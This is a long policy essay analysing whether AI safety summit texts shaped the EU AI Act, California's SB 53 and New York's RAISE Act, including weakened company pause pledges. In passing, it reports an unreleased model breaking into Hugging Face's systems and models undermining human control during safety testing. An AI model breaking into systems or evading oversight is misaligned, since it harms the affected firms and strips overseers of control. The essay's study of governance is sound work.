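The committee also described Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as stressing the need to address "the evidence dilemma", the Report's name for this problem. Newsom did not use that term in the passage the committee quoted. He wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but that its rules should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He vetoed the bill in September 2024, four months before the first full edition of the Report came out.

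In its June 2025 report, California's expert group also used the International AI Safety Report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as disruption of the job market. The legislators kept much less of this division. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers some kinds of misuse and some failures of control, but no systemic risks.

A search for copied wording in the statute would miss these citations. The lack of a citation also doesn't prove that there was no connection. Bengio chaired the Report and helped chair the drafting of the EU's code of practice, so the code's drafters could draw on the same evidence without citing the Report.

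### Authority or ammunition?

Scientists who write such reports hope to help lawmakers decide, but a sceptic would say that lawmakers decide first and then look for something to cite. In 1979, the sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished several uses of research. A finding can settle a decision, research can gradually change how officials think about a problem, or officials can use it to argue for a position they already hold.

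The timing of SB 53 gives reason to doubt that the Report influenced it. The California Senate had already passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 when the committee wrote its analysis, and Senator Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, predated even the interim edition of the Report. The committee could also have cited Newsom's veto message, which made the same case against waiting. The passage from the Report supports either side, since an opponent of the bill could have quoted the half about unnecessary measures.

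It is also hard to find any clause that came from the International AI Safety Report. The committee's amendments on capability thresholds and outside audits followed the California expert report, which made recommendations. The International AI Safety Report makes none by design, so legislators can cite it to argue that a danger is real enough to regulate, but have to find the wording of a rule elsewhere.

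The report may still have helped the bill's supporters. Well-funded trade groups opposed the bill, and one of the main objections to AI safety laws in general was that the evidence was weak. A legislator who was unsure may have found that objection easier to dismiss after reading that experts from dozens of countries had considered it. No published record shows that this changed anyone's vote. The committee's use of "evidence dilemma" is a better sign of a modest influence, the kind Weiss described as a gradual change in how officials think.

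The argument for acting early now also depends less on authority, because legislators can cite incidents and test results directly. When Biden's order came out, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) called its three national security risks "somewhat speculative" (CNAS, 2023). By July 2026, according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, models had surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical misuse, and behaviour that undermines human control had become a major obstacle to safety testing.

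Future citations of the Report may be partly circular. Bengio and colleagues noted in the 2026 edition that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025 and that a few jurisdictions were turning some of these practices into law. A legislator who cites that edition to show that frameworks are accepted practice is indirectly relying on what those companies and other legislatures have done.

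### What became of "red lines"

The Beijing scientists' own term, "red lines", has spread mainly through other non-binding texts. The World Economic Forum (2025) published a proposal for "behavioural red lines" against unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computers and helping with weapons of mass destruction, and cited the Beijing statement as a similar idea. In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the UN General Assembly.

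The organisers define a red line as a prohibition on something "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". They count the Seoul commitments as a precedent, but those commitments allow companies to release a model that crosses a threshold if they adequately mitigate the risk. A red line against models that can disable a power grid would prohibit releasing any such model. The organisers also say that companies have begun to put red lines into practice, but the OpenAI promise they quote is also conditional, since OpenAI would halt development of models with critical cyber abilities only "until" it has specified adequate safeguards.

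This difference probably helps explain why the term is rare in binding rules. EU lawmakers banned some uses of AI outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but they called these "prohibited practices". The Commission had proposed such bans in 2021, three years before the Beijing meeting. California's SB 53 requires companies to describe their thresholds but prohibits no capability. Anthropic did use the term in May 2024, when it wrote of "Red Line Capabilities" that would be too dangerous under its existing safeguards, but by that October its policy called them "Capability Thresholds".

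Red lines have had more success in China. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a risk management framework that uses "red lines" for intolerable thresholds and "yellow lines" for early warning signs. The heads of both organisations sit on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, so they are connected to the Beijing signatories. Those signatories presented their text to senior Chinese officials the day after agreeing it, and the officials responded enthusiastically, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

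The term "red line" alone is poor evidence of a link, however, because Chinese officials have long used it for limits of many kinds, including the minimum area of farmland the country must keep. The Chinese title of the Beijing statement, which AI Safety in China translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", doesn't contain the term. Chinese speakers also use "red line" for quite different AI problems. Ji reported in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'* that government advisers at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in Hainan, wanted the state to set red lines because of threats to jobs and data security.

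The campaign's signatories include lawmakers who write binding rules, such as Senator Wiener and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. Neither the Act nor California's SB 53 can have borrowed from the campaign, because the Act was already in force and legislators had finished SB 53 before the campaign launched.

The campaign's deadline for an international agreement was the end of 2026. That September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also called for international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, more than 27 heads of state and government backed a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The campaign's organisers welcomed it but still asked governments to open negotiations on thresholds, complaining that companies "set,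 measure, and judge their own limits" (CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). In October, about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). By 24 November, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, the head of the United Nations was asking countries to establish safeguards within another year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

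## Promises that were weakened, dropped or never carried out

In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed in pledge IV "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Neither California nor New York put that promise into law, and campaigners were still asking for a similar ban on dangerous models in late 2026. Governments in Seoul also planned to propose risk thresholds, but never did. Tracing only the language that survived, such as "frontier", would overstate the summits' influence.

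### The pledge not to develop or deploy

Yoshua Bengio singled out the companies' commitment to halt their models when he welcomed the Seoul text, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. In AGORA's copy of the text, each company promises to develop and deploy a model further only if it judges that the risk left after safeguards would stay below its thresholds. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve that, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

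The text also lets companies change their approach to any of the eight pledges, so a company could arguably drop pledge IV without breaking the commitments, as long as it publicly explained why.

Two American bills would have made a similar rule law. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces California's version, which would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The original RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used nearly the same test. Neither bill would have banned training a dangerous model, which the Seoul companies had promised not to do. But legislators, rather than companies, set the standard, and the state could have enforced it.

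| Text | Rule for a model that is too dangerous | Who judges the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul pledge IV, May 2024 | Don't develop or deploy it | The company, by its own thresholds |
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Don't release it, or use it except for training and testing | The company, then the state and the courts |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Don't release it, or use it except for development and testing | The company, then the state and the courts |
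| SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | Explain the decision to release it | The company |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Don't proceed with development, release or use | The company, then the AI Office |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | Publish a summary of the risk assessment | The company |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Publish a summary of the risk assessment | The company |

Suppose tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and its developer can't build filters that reliably prevent this. Under the original RAISE Act, New York's attorney general could have sought a fine of up to $10 million and asked a court to block the release. Under the amended act, the developer could lawfully release the model if its own framework allowed the release and it published a summary of its risk assessment.

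According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July draft of SB 53 would have let a company release a model that posed a catastrophic risk, but would have required it to publish its reasons, how it made the decision and the limitations of its assessments. AGORA's copy of the enacted law does not contain this requirement.

The amended New York act still restricts deployment in one way. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and failing to file it can cost $1,000 a day. Releasing a model that is too dangerous does not in itself break the law.

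New York's legislators may have dropped other duties before the bill reached Governor Hochul. Cooley says the original act included yearly audits and whistleblower protections, but the text the legislature passed contains neither.

Both states require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company writes into its framework that it won't release a dangerous model, the state can fine it for breaking that promise. But the company can delete the promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

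Companies can also put a promise in a separate document from the one they write to comply with the law. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's law, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose. OpenAI said its older Preparedness Framework covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The state laws may not cover a pledge that appears only in a voluntary policy, although both forbid materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

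The EU code preserves Pledge IV best. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. As in Seoul, they write their own criteria, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market. Preserving the pledge was easier in the EU than in the United States because the AI Act already required companies to mitigate systemic risks.

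### What company policies promise now

Anthropic had made a similar promise before the Seoul summit. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. The company removed that commitment in February 2026. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

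When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 five months earlier, it warned that without the law, AI companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". The law had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 could not have prevented this, because it requires companies to disclose their policies but not to pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. It is less clear whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments, since it gave its reasons publicly, as those commitments require.

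In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would not deploy models with "High" capabilities until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. But *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

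In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had determined that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which the framework's strictest rules apply. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

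Google DeepMind's 2025 framework still requires internal approval of the safety case for a model at a critical capability level before its general release. In its April 2026 framework, Meta replaced a promise to stop development with an instruction to develop with safeguards.

### The thresholds governments never proposed

In a statement reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, ministers in Seoul set out plans to jointly identify the thresholds at which risks from frontier AI would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They hoped to have proposals ready "for consideration" before the French summit, less than nine months away.

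A complete risk threshold must specify both how bad an outcome is and how likely it is. American nuclear regulators, for example, use a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The ministers named two dangerous capabilities in their statement but gave no level of harm or probability for either.

The governments that signed the Seoul statement published no joint proposals for shared risk thresholds by the Paris summit in February 2025, and the statement issued in Paris contains no thresholds. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had asked for public comments on thresholds in 2024, but governments did not agree on any figures afterwards. They did achieve another goal from the Seoul statement when the first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit. That report needed experts to summarize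 the evidence, while shared thresholds would have needed governments to agree on how much danger to accept.

The lack of government proposals also weakened the companies' pledges, which relied partly on international agreements and advice from governments. Governments never agreed on any thresholds, so each company wrote its own, although Infosecurity Magazine described the thresholds as "specific" and "agreed-upon".

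Later rules still do not include a government-set threshold for acceptable risk. The EU code leaves companies to set their own risk tiers. California's law comes closest, because it sets a minimum level of harm for a catastrophe. But it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", without giving a probability. A developer could not determine from the statute whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths is acceptable, even though 60 deaths is above the minimum.

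### From safety to impact

The summits had begun to give safety less prominence before any of the state laws passed. Leaders in Seoul called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and ministers organised their statement around all three, with six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity.

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Some 60 countries and international bodies signed its Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which deals largely with access to AI, jobs, market concentration and energy use. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government objected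 that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with the guiding themes of people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. Companies made new voluntary commitments on frontier AI there, but these were about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

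Public AI safety institutes also dropped the word "safety" from their names. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes still test models for dangerous abilities, so their technical work changed less than their names. In December 2025 the international network of institutes that leaders had proposed in Seoul also removed "safety" from its name.

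American state legislators still wrote the older vocabulary into law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act came months after the Paris summit, but both regulate "frontier" models and require companies to report "critical safety incidents". The legislators were reworking bills and company policies from 2023 and 2024, so the change of language at the summits had little effect on them. California did make a similar change in the titles of its bills, from the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047) to the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

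### Did companies decide what survived?

One explanation for the lost bans is that legislators could pass only what companies already accepted. A July 2024 letter from Anthropic (2024) to a California legislator supports this view. The company opposed SB 1047 as it then stood and asked for changes, many of which resemble the law California passed the following year.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
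|---|---|
| Make companies publish a safety plan, but leave the contents to them | Largely adopted; the plan must cover ten subjects |
| Penalize false statements about the plan | Adopted |
| Don't create a new agency for frontier models | Adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | Adopted, with 24 hours for emergencies |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Adopted |
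| After a catastrophe, let the quality of the plan affect the company's liability | Not adopted |

Anthropic called that last request "the core of the proposal". It wanted the state to interfere less before harm occurred but hold companies responsible afterwards. California adopted only the first part.

In the letter, Anthropic also cited the promise 16 companies made at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks as evidence that the bill's central idea was reasonable. It didn't mention that the same companies had promised not to deploy models that were too dangerous, and it asked the state not to "prescribe or enforce" what was in their plans.

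California's expert group also recommended greater transparency, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic got what it wanted by lobbying. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", but the opponents it listed were trade groups, and Anthropic supported the bill.

The bans may instead have failed for reasons particular to each state. In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom (2024) did not mention the ban on release. He objected that the bill covered models according to their cost and computing power, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. The ban also did not stop Anthropic (2024) from writing in August 2024, after legislators had amended the bill, that it could "meaningfully improve our ability to prevent serious risks". Anthropic still objected to its provisions on auditing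 and the role of a state agency.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with language nearly identical to SB 53, a law California had already passed, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that legislators won back the 72-hour reporting deadline and a requirement for more detailed frameworks, but not the bill's ban.

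The technology industry also lobbied heavily over the RAISE Act. The San Francisco Public Press describes a three-month campaign by Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives. The American Prospect reports that the industry group Tech:NYC had said it wanted the act to look more like California's law. But Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cites sources who said the group preferred some of the original wording and that Hochul's changes went further than it had asked. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations influenced her decisions. One of the act's sponsors had also raised $250,000 for her campaign.

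New York lost its ban by copying California's text, so the two lost bans are not independent evidence of what the industry would tolerate. This is an example of Galton's problem, which applies to clauses that both texts omit as well as to clauses they share.

The first explanation also needs a qualification. Companies had accepted a non-deployment pledge in Seoul, but the states left it out. Some duties survived even though Anthropic had argued against them, such as New York's 72-hour deadline, which is as short as one the company had told California would probably distract people from dealing with an incident. The difference seems to be who makes the final decision about release. In Seoul each company judged its own models, while the two bans would have let a court overrule the company. The EU code falls between the two, which may help explain why most of the large Western developers signed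 it.

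## What matching words can and cannot show about cause

The fourteen words that recital 110 of the EU AI Act shares with the Bletchley Declaration almost certainly came from the declaration, but the Act would probably impose the same duties on companies without them. The deadline in the Seoul commitments seems to have prompted several companies to publish safety frameworks, though most of the wording in those frameworks came from elsewhere. Someone who looked only for shared wording would therefore overrate Bletchley's influence on the Act and underrate Seoul's influence on companies.

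### Words, rules and conduct

People who say that a summit "influenced" a law may mean that drafters took words from a summit text, that the summit changed what the law requires, or that it changed how companies behave. Comparing texts can show only where the words came from. To show that a summit changed a law's requirements or companies' behaviour, a researcher also has to estimate what lawmakers would have required, or what companies would have done, without the summit.

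*The logic of process tracing tests in the social sciences* distinguishes showing that an event took place, showing that an outcome followed, and showing that the event caused the outcome. Dated texts are good evidence for the first two, but showing the third usually takes a different kind of evidence.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because the model could find software vulnerabilities, and gave access only to vetted organisations. CSIS points out that this was consistent with the Seoul pledge to hold back models that pose unacceptable risks. But Anthropic's own safety policy is eight months older than the pledge, and the company might well have made the same decision without signing the pledge.

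### Six explanations for a match

A later text may resemble a summit text for at least six reasons. The table lists what a researcher should find if each explanation is right, with a likely example.

| Explanation | What a researcher should find | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct borrowing | Odd details that appear only in the earlier text, and drafters who had access to it | Recital 110's phrase about human intent |
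| Common source | An older text that resembles both texts more closely than they resemble each other | The UK definition behind those of Bletchley and Seoul |
| Coevolution | The same people working on both texts, with ideas moving in both directions | The EU code and company frameworks |
| Copying among adopters | Later laws that repeat the first law's changes and omissions | New York's and Illinois's versions of SB 53 |
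| Flow from companies to summits | Company policies that already contained the idea before the summit | Seoul's thresholds tied to safeguards |
| Independent answers to the same problem | Similar duties in different words, without any sign of contact | Duties to assess risk |

Several of these can be true of the same text. For example, companies might propose an idea to a summit's organisers, and legislators might then borrow it from the summit text.

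Companies were involved in the summits from the beginning. Ritchie and colleagues report that the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI governance. A House of Lords committee had proposed a London summit on AI ethics in 2018, so the idea did not come entirely from the companies. Ritchie and colleagues also write that the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from the three frameworks that companies had already adopted. CSIS thinks the text of the commitments probably reflects several rounds of negotiation with AI firms in the weeks before the summit.

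A law that resembles the Seoul commitments may therefore have come more from the companies than from the governments that announced the commitments. The summit could still have mattered if lawmakers would otherwise have ignored the companies' policies. In California, though, legislative staff quoted company documents directly.

### When independent learning looks like diffusion

Political scientists have argued for decades about how to tell whether governments copy one another. They use the term policy diffusion when earlier choices in one place systematically affect later choices in another. Gilardi (2016) stresses that the spread of a policy does not define diffusion. Governments that face similar problems can adopt similar policies without paying attention to one another.

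*Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously* (Braun and Gilardi, 2006) lists several ways one government can affect another, including learning, competition, coercion, common norms and symbolic imitation. These would leave different traces in a text. A government that imitates a respected declaration mainly for show might copy its phrases without imposing new duties, while one that has learned from a policy elsewhere might adopt the duties in entirely different words.

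In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) used a mathematical model to show how easily a researcher can mistake independent learning for diffusion. Governments in the model choose policies in two periods. They know where each policy stands ideologically but not how well it will work, which they may learn between the periods. In one version, each government learns only from its own experience, while in the other it also learns from other governments' experiments.

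Because the two versions produced similar results, Volden and colleagues concluded that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. Suppose two states with similar politics both try a reporting rule, find it cheap and keep it, while two states with different politics never try it. To a researcher, this would look like copying among like-minded states, even if no official had read another state's law. Adam (2015) later simulated governments that learned in these two ways and also found that clusters of similar policies can lead researchers to see diffusion where there is none.

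This criticism applies to some of the evidence about AI rules much more than to the rest. Independent learning could explain why both the EU and California want companies to assess severe risks, but it could hardly explain why New York's definition of a frontier model is nearly identical to California's, because legislators working separately are unlikely to choose almost the same words. It could more easily explain structural matches, such as the one between the Seoul pledges and the EU code, since any careful regulator might decide to have companies assess a risk, compare it with a limit and apply safeguards.

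Learning between governments is easier to detect when the results of a policy are known. Gilardi (2012), in *Interdependence*, describes a study of American health insurance programmes for children, which found that states were more likely to adopt policies that had raised the insurance rate among poor children elsewhere. A state that ignored the others would have had no reason to favour their successful policies. Legislators had no comparable results for frontier AI laws. SB 53 had been in force for less than three months when New York amended its law to match, so New York could have learned that such a law was politically acceptable, but not whether it prevented catastrophes.

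Galton's problem applies here too. Gilardi quotes a rule that a group of systems made similar by diffusion counts as only one independent observation. The New York and Illinois laws therefore add very little to the evidence that a summit influenced California.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Process tracing is a method for testing a causal claim about a single case. A researcher works out what steps must have happened if the claim is true and looks for evidence of each one. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera popularised several tests for such evidence in 1997.

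A claim must pass a hoop test to stay under consideration, but passing doesn't prove it. If a murder was committed in London, a suspect who was in Paris that night is innocent, but being in London doesn't prove guilt, because millions of other people were there too. For claims about borrowing, the most useful hoop test is usually the date. TASO's *Process tracing*, a guide from a British organisation that evaluates higher education programmes, recommends building a timeline partly to check that the supposed cause came before the effect. The claim that the Seoul commitments shaped the AI Act fails this test, because the Act's text was already settled when the commitments were made.

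Passing a smoking-gun test is strong evidence for a claim, but failing it does not disprove the claim. Finding a suspect over the body with a smoking gun strongly suggests guilt, but a murderer may have had time to hide the weapon. Similarly, a drafter's note crediting a clause to the Bletchley Declaration would be strong evidence of influence, but the drafter could have used the declaration without leaving a note. Blatter treats "confessions", in which the people involved explain why they acted, as a separate kind of evidence. Confessions can be valuable but also self-serving, since politicians like to take credit for laws.

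Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, see no need to sort evidence into named tests, because evidence varies in strength by degree. They would instead ask how likely the evidence is under each competing explanation. With E as the evidence and H₁ and H₂ as two explanations, Bayes' rule gives

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

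The new odds between two explanations are the old odds multiplied by how much better one of them predicts the evidence.

Fairfield and Charman insist on naming the rival explanations, because the same clue can be strong evidence against one and weak evidence against another. In their example, police find a suspect's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove is strong evidence of guilt if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is the glove owner's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. Similarly, a phrase shared by a summit text and a law may be strong evidence against coincidence but almost no evidence against both texts having drawn on a common source.

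### Recital 110 without Bletchley

The claim that recital 110 took wording from the Bletchley declaration passes the obvious hoop tests, since the declaration came first and European officials had a copy. The evidence also comes close to a smoking gun, because the shared phrase is awkward and the EU AI Act refers to "international approaches". Both texts could still have drawn on a common source, but nobody has produced one that contains the phrase.

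The evidence is much weaker for the claim that Bletchley led the EU to regulate the most capable models. Spain had proposed extra duties for such models before the summit. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach after their meeting of 24 October, a week before the declaration, and that Parliament had given up its plan to regulate all foundation models alike.

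Support for these rules shrank in November, the opposite of what we would expect if signing the declaration had made governments keener on them. By the middle of the month France and Germany, both signatories, were opposing the tiered approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. The declaration may have encouraged other negotiators, but it didn't persuade two of the EU's most powerful governments to accept special duties for the most capable models.

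The two-tier approach the EU eventually adopted could have come from sources other than the declaration. On 1 December Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that studies foundation models, published a detailed two-tier plan as a possible compromise between the negotiators. The centre listed Parliament's position, the G7 code, President Biden's executive order and scientific research as its sources, and did not mention the declaration. It was not a party to the negotiations, so this shows only which texts well-informed outsiders had in mind. The EU's Digital Services Act also had two tiers, with general duties for all online platforms and heavier ones for the largest.

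The Bletchley phrase may have entered the Act several weeks earlier than the surviving draft of January 2024 suggests. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written before the final text was available, describes the recital's list of risks as part of the political agreement of 8 December. That date would still be well after Spain's proposal.

Without the Bletchley summit, recital 110 would probably still have contained the G7's list of risks, but without one phrase, and the Act's duties would have been much the same. The summit's effect on the "match or exceed" definition is harder to judge. Negotiators needed some way to describe the most capable models, and without the British wording they might have relied even more on the compute threshold, which would probably have covered most of the same companies.

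### California without Seoul

California's legislators could have taken the term "frontier AI framework" in SB 53 from the Seoul commitments, which were made more than a year earlier. But Meta had already used the same title, so they could also have taken it from Meta. The duty to write a safety document cannot have originated in Seoul, because SB 1047 contained it before the summit.

There is also no direct evidence of influence from Seoul. The committee staff named many other sources but did not mention Seoul, which makes a large direct influence unlikely. If they had named only a few sources, the omission would mean little.

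The best argument that Seoul influenced California is that the commitments led more companies to publish frameworks, so by 2025 legislators could describe frameworks as an industry best practice. Anthropic made a similar argument in its July 2024 letter, but that letter was about SB 1047, and nobody has shown that it affected votes on either bill.

Without the Seoul summit, California would probably still have passed a law requiring published frameworks. It had the earlier bill, the expert report Governor Newsom had requested, and three company frameworks to work from. But fewer companies might have had frameworks by then, and opponents could have argued more convincingly that the state was imposing a few developers' practices on everyone else.

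### A Bayesian estimate for the February rush

The case for a summit's influence is strongest for the frameworks that five of the original Seoul signatories published just before the Paris deadline in February 2025. Suppose three explanations for the timing start out equally probable: the deadline mainly determined it, the companies were mainly preparing for EU rules, or they were mainly following one another. The next step is to estimate how likely a rush to publish in those weeks would have been under each explanation. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

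| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of a February rush if it is right | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul deadline | 33% | 40% | 80% |
| EU rules | 33% | 5% | 10% |
| Following one another | 33% | 5% | 10% |

The deadline gets only 40% because companies often miss voluntary deadlines, and several missed this one. The EU rules get 5% because the relevant duties didn't begin until August, so a company preparing for them had no particular reason to publish in February. Each updated probability is that row's share of the total, which for the deadline is 40 / (40 + 5 + 5), or 80%.

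The result depends a good deal on the inputs. Someone who thought the EU rules had a 35% chance of producing a February rush would end at 50% for the deadline. Someone who accepted the table's estimates but started with only 10% for the deadline and 45% for each rival would end at 47%. Fairfield and Charman warn that such numbers involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". They think the exercise is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree. Here a sceptic would have to explain why EU rules, or the example of other companies, would have led to publication in those weeks.

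The companies watch one another, so their dates should not be counted as separate evidence. If five companies had picked dates independently and at random between the Seoul and Paris summits, the chance of all five landing in the last two weeks would be about one in 2.4 million. Because the dates weren't independent, that figure would make the case that the deadline affected their timing look much stronger than it is.

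Companies already inclined to publish a framework may have been more willing to sign in Seoul. Gilardi describes a similar problem in research on social influence, where people may choose friends who are already like them. The companies' earlier inclination would help explain why they published at all, but not why five of them did so within days of one another.

Without the deadline, some of these companies would probably have published later. Amazon and Microsoft both signed the EU code, which requires a framework, and California's law would soon have applied to the largest American developers. The deadline may have brought their publication forward by several months to a year. Naver, a South Korean company, and G42, from the United Arab Emirates, were probably under less pressure from those laws, so they are more likely to have published nothing without the deadline.

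The estimate concerns the date of publication and doesn't show that any company tested its models more carefully as a result. A company could have written down what it already did, or made promises that its engineers never carried out.

### The argument for coevolution

CSIS argues that the rules developed together between the autumn of 2023 and 2025 because many of the same people and organisations worked on them, which would explain why the texts resemble one another. It doubts that the EU exported its rules to the rest of the world, a process scholars call the Brussels effect.

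Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047. Shortly after Newsom vetoed it, he began chairing the group that drafted the EU code's measures on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the code's transparency group and also co-wrote the California expert report. CSIS adds that state legislators coordinated their bills, and that many of the same campaign groups took part in the EU code and the state debates, some with money from the same philanthropic funders. Since only a few companies can afford to build frontier models, the regulators also heard from mostly the same companies.

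This evidence fits the pattern of matches fairly well. People who carry an idea from one project to another usually explain it in their own words, so coevolution would produce structural matches and few verbatim ones, as we see among the Seoul commitments, the EU code and SB 53. Coevolution would also let ideas travel in both directions, as they did between California and New York. Gilardi describes a similar process among professionals, who develop shared ideas about proper practice through close, repeated contact, whether or not the practice is effective.

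Still, Bengio's and Bommasani's roles show only that they could have carried ideas between the projects. To show that they carried a particular idea, a researcher would need evidence such as a memo in which one of them proposed a clause from the other project. The transparency measures would be a good place to look, because Bommasani worked on transparency in both projects.

Coevolution is also hard to test by looking for resemblances, because almost any two AI laws of these years share a contributor, so almost any resemblance could count as support for the theory. It explains differences less well. Bengio argued in the EU that companies should not "grade their own homework", and the final code requires outside evaluations with some exceptions, but California dropped compulsory audits from SB 53. The same experts and companies were active in both places, so local politics must explain much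 of the difference.

Under CSIS's account, the summits could still have mattered, because they were one of the places where these people met and worked. Bengio, for example, led the scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley before he worked on the EU code. But he was already advising the British government and had signed statements on AI risk by then, so he would probably have been an obvious choice for the EU anyway.

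### Influence that leaves no shared phrase

Some of the summits' most important effects may not appear in the wording of any law. At Bletchley, governments and developers agreed to work together on testing AI models, and Britain turned its taskforce into the first government AI safety institute. The United States set up its own around the same time. By June 2026, according to CSIS, the renamed American institute had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. These agreements changed what companies do, but a search of statutes for summit language would not find them.

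Here too the summit may deserve only part of the credit. The British taskforce already existed, and President Biden's executive order came out before the declaration. Both governments might have started testing models without a summit, though they probably would have cooperated less.

Institutions can also affect what later drafters propose. In its December 2023 plan for the AI Act, Stanford CRFM recommended that the EU's AI Office develop evaluations in coordination with the new British and American institutes. A search for quotations from the Bletchley Declaration would find no match in that sentence, even though the British institute had opened at the time of the summit.

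A summit can also give politicians an occasion to make demands. Peter Kyle, then technology spokesperson for Britain's opposition Labour Party, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by calling for binding requirements on developers of powerful AI. Ritchie and colleagues record that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won the election but had not passed such a law when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. The manifesto used none of the summit's special vocabulary, and there was no statute to search for it. Kyle's response is evidence of a link between the summit and the promise, though Labour could have made the promise anyway.

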